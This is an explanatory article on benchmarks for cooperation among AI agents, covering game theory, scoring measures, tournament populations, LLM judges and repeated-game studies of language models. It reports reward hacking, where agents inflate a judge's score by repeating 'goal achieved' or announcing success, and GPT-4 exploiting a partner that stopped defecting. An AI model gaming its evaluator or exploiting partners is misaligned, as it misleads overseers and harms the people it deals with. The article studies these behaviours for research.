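# Benchmarks for cooperation in AI systems and what they miss

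## Games, incentives and agents

A cooperation benchmark is a standard test of how AI systems behave when the result for each depends on what the others do. Cooperation means acting so that a group's members end up better off than if each pursued only their own gain. Researchers have studied it in computer programs since at least 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between rival strategies. They now study it in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Most of the tests borrow their design from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

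Suppose two shoppers each send a software agent into the same second-hand market to buy a bicycle. One agent learns that one of the bicycles has a cracked frame, and the other learns that one of the sellers drops his prices late in the day. If they share what they know, both shoppers avoid a bad purchase and pay less. But either agent could keep its information to itself. The first, for example, could let the second spend its budget on the cracked bicycle, then buy a cheap one without a rival bidder. An observer can't tell from low prices alone whether the agents cooperated, because low prices may come from luck or from sellers who bargain weakly. The observer also needs to know what each agent knew and could have shared, what it did, how each shopper fared, and how they would have fared if each agent had looked after only its own shopper. The observer should consider the sellers too, because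 if the two agents agree never to bid against each other, the shoppers gain at the sellers' expense.

Markets of this kind already exist on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week, with no human approving any deal. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some employees had a weaker model than others. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, yet employees rated the two models' deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed). This was a pilot with volunteers, but if people cannot tell from the outcome how well an agent has served them, they have a reason to want a controlled test.

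### How cooperation became a research aim

For a long time, the most celebrated work on several AI systems at once was about beating an opponent at backgammon, chess, Go, poker or the video game StarCraft. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that the field had focused too much on such contests. It sorted papers by keyword and counted citations, a method it admits is rough, but the gap it found was wide. Machine-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

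"Cooperative AI" is research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It differs from alignment, which tries to make an AI system's aims match what its user intends. Alignment concerns one person and that person's machine, so two perfectly aligned agents may still cause problems for each other's users. Cooperative AI takes everybody's preferences as given and looks for ways in which parties with different preferences can all do better.

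Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents that serve their users faithfully will inherit their users' conflicts, so alignment alone cannot prevent conflict between agents. They also criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and they call for tests of cooperation and studies of how well such tests match real use. Researchers have since published many cooperation tests, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on public leaderboards in April 2026 concerned multi-agent systems.

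### Common, opposed and mixed interests

How hard it is to cooperate depends first on how far the parties' interests agree. In a common-interest setting, whatever is better for one party is better for all. Hammond and colleagues point out that teammates who win or lose together have a common interest, but two agents that want the same prize do not if only one can win it. In a zero-sum setting, one party's gain is always another's loss, and cooperation is impossible. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

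A sale is a simple example of the mixed kind. In Anthropic's market, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two runs, once for $38 and once for $65. The buyer had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. Both sides chose to trade at either price, so they shared an interest in making a deal, but their interests were opposed over who got the $27 between the two prices.

Most interactions involve mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that are possible when two players have two options each and games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes. In the great majority of these games, the players have some interests in common. With three players, two can usually gain by joining forces, even if only against the third.

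Coordination is narrower than cooperation. It means choosing compatible actions when the parties already want the same outcome. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right, and neither choice requires anyone to give something up for the others. Coordination can still fail if the parties follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. When paired on a simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both conventions are meant to let the ambulance through, and either would work if both models followed it.

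### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The harder problem is the social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by defecting, or serving itself at the group's expense, but all are worse off if all defect. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. Tewolde and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player A's first in each pair.

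| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In either case A gets one more point by defecting, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it gives a better result whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs. So two players who each reason correctly about their own payoffs will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

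Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium, because either player can leave mutual cooperation and get 3 by defecting, and where only one player defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Yet both players do better under mutual cooperation than at the equilibrium, so moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

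Dafoe and colleagues say that players cooperate when their combined actions are a Pareto improvement on something else they might have done. If nothing worse was possible, the players had no opportunity to cooperate, so a test that no agent could fail does not measure cooperation.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. By that definition, mutual defection is conflict. When A defects and B cooperates, A exploits B, but the outcome is not conflict because any change would leave A worse off. If a researcher adds up the payoffs instead, this outcome scores 3, between mutual defection at 2 and mutual cooperation at 4. Choosing how to score outcomes therefore means deciding what matters.

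The argument from dominance applies to a single meeting with no enforceable promises. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's defection in a later round, so a sensible player can do better by cooperating.

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other player will do. In the version Dafoe and colleagues describe, two hunters get 1 each if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Neither hunter gains by deserting a successful stag hunt, so if one announces "stag", the other has good reason to believe it. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible, because the speaker does better by breaking it. Tewolde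 and colleagues report that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and the much newer GPT-5.2, regularly struggled to find and play the better equilibrium in the stag hunt, so a model can miss a joint gain without having a selfish motive.

Researchers often use the public goods game to study situations with more than two parties. In a three-player version, each player holds 1 unit, and all three decide at the same time whether to contribute it to a common pot or keep it. The pot grows by a factor of 1.5, and all three share it equally, including anyone who kept their unit. Each contribution therefore returns 0.5 units to every player.

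| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping the unit yields 0.5 more than contributing it in every row, so keeping strictly dominates contributing. If all three players contribute, they get 1.5 each, compared with the 1 each they started with if none does. If only one player keeps the unit, that free-rider gets 2 and the two contributors get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, so the free-rider takes the whole gain.

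The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributions help the group, but smaller than the number of players, so that they hurt the contributor. It gets worse as the group grows because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the benefit of a contribution is split more ways while the contributor gives up the same amount. With thirty players and the same multiplier, a contribution of 1 would return only 0.05 to the contributor.

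### Learned players, language models and the parts of a benchmark

Game theory assumes a player's payoffs capture everything the player cares about. How well this assumption fits an AI system depends on how its makers built it. Two kinds of agent are common in this field.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward in response, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward. If the designers set the rewards according to the table above, the table shapes the agent's behavior. Such an agent can do only what it was trained to do, so one trained on the prisoner's dilemma cannot play a public goods game without further training.

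An LLM agent is a large language model set up to take actions, often over many steps, in pursuit of a goal. Because the model has learned from a vast body of text, it can read the rules of an unfamiliar game in plain English and reply with a move. Tewolde and colleagues rely on this ability to test the same six models on more than twenty cooperation problems. But the payoffs are only described in the model's instructions, and nothing guarantees that they govern its behaviour in the way reward governs the training of reinforcement learning agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also warns that the classic games probably occur in the training text, and that LLM agents often respond to changes in a story's wording even when the payoffs stay the same.

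A benchmark for any agent has four parts: a task, partners, instructions and a score. In *CoopEval*, the task is one of four social dilemmas, including the two above, with or without an added arrangement meant to support cooperation. The partners are the six models being tested, which play with copies of themselves (self-play) and with each other (cross-play). A fixed set of partners like this is called a background population. The researchers instruct every model to maximise its own total points. They calculate the score by averaging the payoffs and rescaling them so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

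A change to any of the four can change the result. The instructions matter in the single-round dilemmas, for example. The newer models defected nearly every time, which is the right answer for a player told to maximise its own points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that these models follow the logic of the game, but it is little evidence of what they would do for a user who had asked them to be fair or had not mentioned fairness. Partners matter too, because according to Tewolde and colleagues, games of this sort have no independent yardstick, and one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of others.

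### Capability and propensity

If one of the two bicycle-buying agents never mentions the cracked frame, it may not have worked out that the other agent would want to know, or it may have worked this out and stayed silent. The outcome for the shoppers is the same, but in the first case the agent lacks a capability, and in the second it has a propensity to withhold information. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses deception as its example, distinguishing the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so. A system may also have a capability but fail to display it on a given occasion, which is why *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display.

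The confusion can also make a model look better than it is. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round dilemmas and so looked the kindest of the group. Its written reasoning suggests a less admirable explanation, because it sometimes identified the dominant action correctly and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence may be mistaken for safe behaviour. Its broader claim that present LLM agents are not very strategic already looks dated, since Tewolde and colleagues found that models mostly justified their moves, at least in part, by their own payoff and by what counts as an equilibrium.

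Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. With a capability, more is never worse. The usual model gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot be right for propensities, where too much can be as bad as too little. They offer a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both get it wrong. So they multiply two S-curves, one rising and one falling:

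P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1.

The researchers wrote questions easy enough that a wrong answer would most likely reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one does not know. None of these is a tendency to cooperate, and the suitable range for cooperation would presumably depend on the partner. For example, an agent that passes on every tip serves its shopper well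 if the other agent does the same, but badly if the other agent takes tips without sharing any.

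## What a cooperation score counts

Most cooperation benchmarks record every move and payoff, which researchers then reduce to a few numbers. The choice of numbers can determine which agent looks cooperative, even when the record itself is undisputed.

### Measures computed from moves and payoffs

The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative choices divided by the number of all choices. An agent's own payoff, R, is the sum of what it received over all the rounds of a game. Collective welfare, W, is the sum of R over all N players, or that sum divided by N. Totals from different games are not comparable, so Tewolde and colleagues put them on a common scale:

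rescaled welfare = (W − W_D) / (W_C − W_D)

Here W_D is the total when everyone defects and W_C the total when everyone cooperates.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track a group whose members have mixed incentives. They used four. Their agents picked apples in a simulated orchard where fruit grew back faster the more unpicked apples hung nearby, and an agent could hit another with a beam that removed it from the game for 25 steps. Efficiency is collective welfare per time step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual measure of inequality:

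equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The double sum adds up the payoff gaps between all pairs of players, counting each pair twice. Sustainability is the average time step at which players collected their rewards, so a group that strips the orchard early gets a low score. Peace is the average number of players not in a time-out.

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows where several of these measures differ. Suppose two players play it for ten rounds. One possible strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

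| Ten rounds between | Payoffs | Cooperation rate | Total | Rescaled welfare | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players who always cooperate | 20, 20 | 100% | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Two players who always defect | 10, 10 | 0% | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| One who always cooperates, one who always defects | 0, 30 | 50% | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two who cooperate for five rounds, then defect for five | 15, 15 | 50% | 30 | 0.5 | 1 |
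| Tit-for-tat and one who always defects | 9, 12 | 5% | 21 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

A cooperation rate of 50% can describe two players who treated each other alike or a pair in which one exploited the other for ten rounds. The total payoff is 30 either way. An equality score distinguishes the two cases, but it is also perfect when both players defect throughout and keep each other's payoffs low. Its lowest possible value is 1/N, where N is the number of players, so a score of 0.5 is the worst result for two players and a middling one for ten. A cooperation rate alone also doesn't distinguish retaliation from exploitation. Tit-for-tat never defects first, but it cooperates in only one round of ten against a constant defector.

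In this table, rescaled welfare always matches the cooperation rate, but only because each cooperative move in this game takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. The total is 20 in both cases, so rescaled welfare is at its maximum of 1 even when the investor gets nothing.

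The scale is harder to interpret when researchers apply it to one agent's payoff. GPT-4o averaged −0.13 in the single-round dilemmas, worse than if everyone had defected, because it often cooperated with models that defected. A Gemini model averaged 1.14 in games where players could sign contracts, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. A high score here means that the agent did well for itself, whether or not it helped anyone else.

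The sustainability score also doesn't reflect how much a group harvests. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that picks apples at an even pace scores about 500, but so does a group in which each member picks a single apple at step 500. The measures can move in opposite directions. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues' agents recovered from a collapse of the orchard. Efficiency and sustainability rose but peace fell, because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time. Anyone who looked only at efficiency and sustainability would probably have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

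Newer tests of language models have the same problem. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten copies of a model tasks that required them to exchange information. Groups of o3-mini and of Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same Gini coefficient (0.075 and 0.078), but the o3-mini groups finished 103 tasks on average and the Sonnet groups 132. Agents can also answer requests truthfully and still fail to finish their own work. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% of requests truthfully and GPT-5-mini only 45%, yet the GPT-4.1-mini groups completed 6% of what perfect play would have achieved and the GPT-5-mini groups 39%.

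All these measures count only the players, so a pact between the two bicycle buyers could earn perfect scores at the sellers' expense.

### Why a ranking needs a population

Now let always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat play a small tournament in which each strategy meets all three, itself included, for ten rounds.

| Payoff to | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Mean |
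|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 20 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Always-defect | 30 | 10 | 12 | 17.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 | 20 | 16.3 |

The defector leads because it takes 30 points from always-cooperate. If the organiser removes always-cooperate, the means become 11 for the defector and 14.5 for tit-for-tat, so the order reverses even though both strategies play exactly as before. The order also reverses if the organiser keeps always-cooperate and enters tit-for-tat twice, which gives the defector a mean of 16 and tit-for-tat 17.25.

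More generally, let c, d and t be the shares of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat among the partners. The defector's mean then exceeds tit-for-tat's by

10c + d − 8t

With equal shares, the difference is 1 point. Without always-cooperate players, the defector leads only if defectors outnumber tit-for-tat players by more than eight to one. Scores in a mixed-motive game depend on an agent's partners, so a claim that one agent is better than another is incomplete unless it specifies those partners.

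A balanced tournament compares its entrants fairly, but the result still holds only for that field. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games, matching each model about equally often with each of the others. In the two-player games, whichever player scored higher won. In the example above, the defector outscores always-cooperate 30 to 0 and tit-for-tat 12 to 9, while tit-for-tat never outscores anybody. Counting wins therefore puts the defector first whether or not always-cooperate takes part. It also turns a mixed-motive game into a contest, so an agent that would rather have 20 points each than win 12 to 9 looks weak.

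Replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, lets the population change in response to results. In a simple version, each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its payoff:

new share = old share × (strategy's mean payoff / population's mean payoff)

Starting from equal shares, the defector first grows to about 43% of the population. As it crowds out the unconditional cooperators, it has fewer of them to exploit. After two steps, tit-for-tat already earns more than the defector, which eventually dies out, leaving about seventeen tit-for-tat players for every unconditional cooperator. Against this final population, unconditional cooperation earns 20, the same as tit-for-tat, though it came last in the original tournament.

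Tewolde and colleagues start from equal shares of their six models, run 1,000 such steps, and score each model against the population that remains. This can change a model's rank considerably. In the public goods game with contracts, a small Qwen model fell from second-best to second-worst.

Replicator dynamics assumes that people switch to agents that earn more, that they choose only among the agents already entered, and that the agents themselves stay the same. The researcher also chooses the starting mix of agents, which can change the outcome. If only defectors and tit-for-tat players are present and tit-for-tat players start as less than a ninth of the population, the defectors take over. The method therefore shows which agents would survive in a particular kind of market, which may not be the kind in which people will use them.

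In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a rating that stays the same when someone enters a copy of an existing strategy, a property they call clone invariance. Earlier ratings with this property worked only for two-player zero-sum games. Using a variant of rock-paper-scissors, they show that an evaluator who uses plain averages can change which strategy ranks first by filling the population with players who favour one move.

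Their solution uses a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a referee who will draw a strategy for each player from a lottery whose odds everyone knows. Before the draw, each player may agree to play whatever the referee assigns or may opt out and commit to one fixed strategy. The lottery is an equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by opting out. A strategy's deviation rating is the expected change in payoff for a player who opts out in order to play it:

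rating of s = Σ σ(a) × [G(s, a₋) − G(a)]

Here σ(a) is the probability that the lottery assigns the combination of strategies a, G(a) is the player's payoff from following a, and G(s, a₋) is the player's payoff from playing s while the others follow a. At an equilibrium the rating can't exceed 0, and worse strategies have lower ratings. Many lotteries may qualify as equilibria, so the procedure picks the strictest. It makes the largest gain from opting out as small as possible, fixes the strategies that have reached this limit, and repeats the step for the rest.

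In the ten-round example, this procedure selects a lottery in which both players always defect with probability 8/9 and both play tit-for-tat with probability 1/9. A player who follows the lottery averages 11.1 points. A player who opts out averages 10.2 with always-defect or tit-for-tat and 2.2 with always-cooperate. Subtracting 11.1 from each gives always-defect and tit-for-tat the same rating, −0.9, and always-cooperate −8.9. Removing always-cooperate or entering tit-for-tat twice does not break the tie.

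That is a real improvement on an average that flips, but a tie is barely a ranking, and it rests on an equilibrium worth 11.1 points when mutual tit-for-tat would score 20. Marris and colleagues defend their choice partly by arguing that strict equilibria tend to yield high payoffs, but this one does not. In their own simulation, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a population with random newcomers. In the game that was not zero-sum, deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium and plain averages did not, but average payoffs developed about equally under both. Closeness to equilibrium is a doubtful goal for a benchmark of cooperation, since mutual defection in a single round is also an equilibrium.

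Deviation ratings can also change when a new strategy is added, though not when an existing one is copied. They require a payoff for every combination of strategies, as does replicator dynamics. Tewolde and colleagues could not use either method for games in which agents changed partners every round, because those games did not yield a full set of payoffs.

### Scores given by a judge

Many social tasks have no payoff table. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests two agents as they play characters with private goals. One may want to buy a chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90, and neither knows the other's target. They talk or act for up to 20 turns. GPT-4 then answers the same questions about the episode as human raters do, giving a whole-number score and a reason for each of seven dimensions.

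The table gives GPT-4's average scores as a player. It also gives the correlation between GPT-4's ratings as a judge and people's ratings, for characters played by models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Dimension | What the judge rates | Range | GPT-4's average as a player | Correlation with human ratings |
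|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the agent achieved its own goal | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | Gains and losses, short and long term | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | Whether the tie to the other character improved | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.56 |
| Believability | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 0.45 |
| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
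| Knowledge | New and important information gained | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 0.33 |
| Secret | Failure to keep private matters private | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

The overall score is the unweighted mean of the seven dimensions, which is 3.31 for GPT-4. Believability accounts for 40% of that score, although convincing acting has little to do with cooperation. None of the dimensions measures whether the partner achieved its goal. An agent that smoothly talks its partner into a bad deal could score well on goal completion, money and believability, and would lose points only if the judge noticed damage to the relationship or a broken rule.

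Researchers still report this average as a main result, but not always on the same scale. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives the financial dimension a range of 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5, which raises the highest possible overall score from 5.7 to 6.4.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters on some dimensions, "with some caution". It tended to give higher scores than people did, especially on secrets and social rules. Its scores also matched human ratings less closely when people played the characters. The correlation for financial benefits fell from 0.62 to 0.34, though the correlation for goal completion was still 0.78. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so their ratings are an imperfect standard too. Judged scores also depend on the partner, just as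 payoffs do. For example, GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend when its partner, Meta's older Llama 2 model, kept ignoring its questions.

A judge can pass this kind of check and still give misleading scores once developers train agents on its ratings. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 and a GPT-4 agent 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings widened as training went on.

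*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists crude examples of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task better. The agents repeated phrases such as "goal achieved", congratulated themselves on a perfect conversation, or announced that they had completed 100% of the goal.

The judges used in these studies are now old, and results with newer ones are inconclusive. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five people and OpenAI's o4-mini rated a sample of conversations. The model's ratings of collaborativeness had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, which the researchers considered comparable to the agreement among the five people.

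*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from stronger judges. Each judge saw two replies to the same social situation and decided whether one was better, both were good or both were poor. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the experts' label in 43–45% of 152 cases, while a human annotator matched it in 84%. The models' written reasons agreed with the experts' in 16–25% of cases, compared with 76% for the human. The sample is small and each reply was a single turn, so the figures don't carry over directly to long negotiations. But the human's 84% shows that people could do the task fairly consistently, so vague questions can't explain the whole shortfall.

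Simple percentages of agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If 95 of 100 conversations contain no breach of a rule, a judge that always answers "no breach" agrees with a careful reader 95 times but misses all five breaches. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in safety ratings, where one label dominated, and warns that adding more judges does not automatically help. The same problem probably affects SOTOPIA's scores for secrets and social rules, whose averages are close to zero.

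The best recent figure for a judge comes from games whose rules determine the winner. He et al. applied SOTOPIA's scoring to their social games and found that the judge favoured the winner in 92.5% of comparisons, counting a tie in the judge's scores as half an agreement. This is weak evidence of how well a judge would rate whether an agent dealt fairly with its partner, because no rule determines that.

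## Repeated games with language models

When players meet repeatedly, one that defects can lose its gain in later rounds. Axelrod built his tournaments around this possibility, having computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. Tit-for-tat won. It never outscores its partner, so it won through long runs of mutual cooperation. One lesson Axelrod drew was never to defect first.

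Whether this is good advice depends on how long the game is likely to last and whether the players know when it will end. Tests of language models differ on both points, so their cooperation rates are hard to compare.

### How likely another round must be

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points a round. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who never defects can expect

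2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 3 points once, but only 1 point in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating scores at least as many expected points as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. The threshold is one half because defecting gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), reaches 1 when δ is one half.

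For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection. The threshold rises with T. If T is 7, R is 3 and P is 1, the probability of another round must be at least two thirds.

In their repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, so a player could expect four more rounds after the current one. Defecting against grim trigger then gains 1 point immediately but loses an expected 4 points later. They also tried 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the models cooperated about as often. This doesn't show that the models ignored δ, because all three values are high enough for the threat of punishment to deter defection. A value of 0.3, which is too low for the threat to work, would have been a harder test.

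Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because neither gains by cooperating alone. If the players use grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. A tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does.

### What a known last round changes

Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so the argument from dominance applies and both defect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the start, so both players defect in all ten rounds. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

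The backward induction argument assumes that each player is sure the other will reason the same way. Against a partner known to play tit-for-tat, cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 21 points, compared with 12 for defecting throughout. A player who thinks the partner might be a reciprocator can therefore have good reason to cooperate until near the end. People do not strictly follow backward induction either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites experiments in which 10–20% of people still cooperated in the final round.

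A model that cooperates early in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma has not necessarily made a mistake, but defecting in the final round earns more whatever the partner does.

### Early models and the partner who defects once

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. The models played 1,224 ten-round games, covering all the main types of two-player game with two options. The prompt listed the payoffs and the moves so far, labelled the options with neutral letters, and asked for a one-letter reply. The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour.

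GPT-4 had the best overall score, 0.854, and did slightly better in prisoner's dilemmas, at 0.871. Its success there did not come from cooperation. In one test, its partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game.

The payoffs in this game were 10, 8, 5 and 0, so GPT-4's play earned it 90 points and its partner 10. Tit-for-tat would have defected once in return and then gone back to cooperating, which would have earned each player 74 points. By the study's measure, GPT-4 did better than tit-for-tat would have, although the pair together earned 100 points instead of 148.

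This partner never retaliates, so the test cannot distinguish a player that holds a grudge from one that exploits an easy target. When told in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which looks like exploitation. But when told that players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again, which looks more like forgiveness. Changing the option labels, units and cover story made little difference.

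Akata and colleagues found a clearer failure in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a partner that alternated. When asked, it correctly predicted the partner's alternation from round five, but it did not act on the prediction. It began to alternate when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Someone who saw only a low score in the original version might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 couldn't recognise the pattern.

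Not all early models were as unforgiving as GPT-4. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Nicer than Humans*, a 2024 study by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, found that earlier language models were especially forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and retaliated less than people do. Showing the models more or less of the game's history made little difference, a result that Tewolde and colleagues replicated with newer models.

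### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's study is much larger, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds, the rules and the full history, using randomised neutral labels, and then asked for a move. The example prompt that Affonso prints does not give the model a goal.

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models' rates are averages over ten cooperation games, including public goods games and a shared-resource game, although one of the study's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates.

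The models differed far less on coordination, where all 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean. Affonso concludes that models converge on strategic competence and diverge on willingness to cooperate. The contrast is large, but the coordination category includes matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Similar scores on that game are hardly evidence of a shared ability to coordinate.

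Affonso also reports that OpenAI's models have become less cooperative and Google's more so. The pattern is less clear when models of the same class are compared.

| Model line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
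| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

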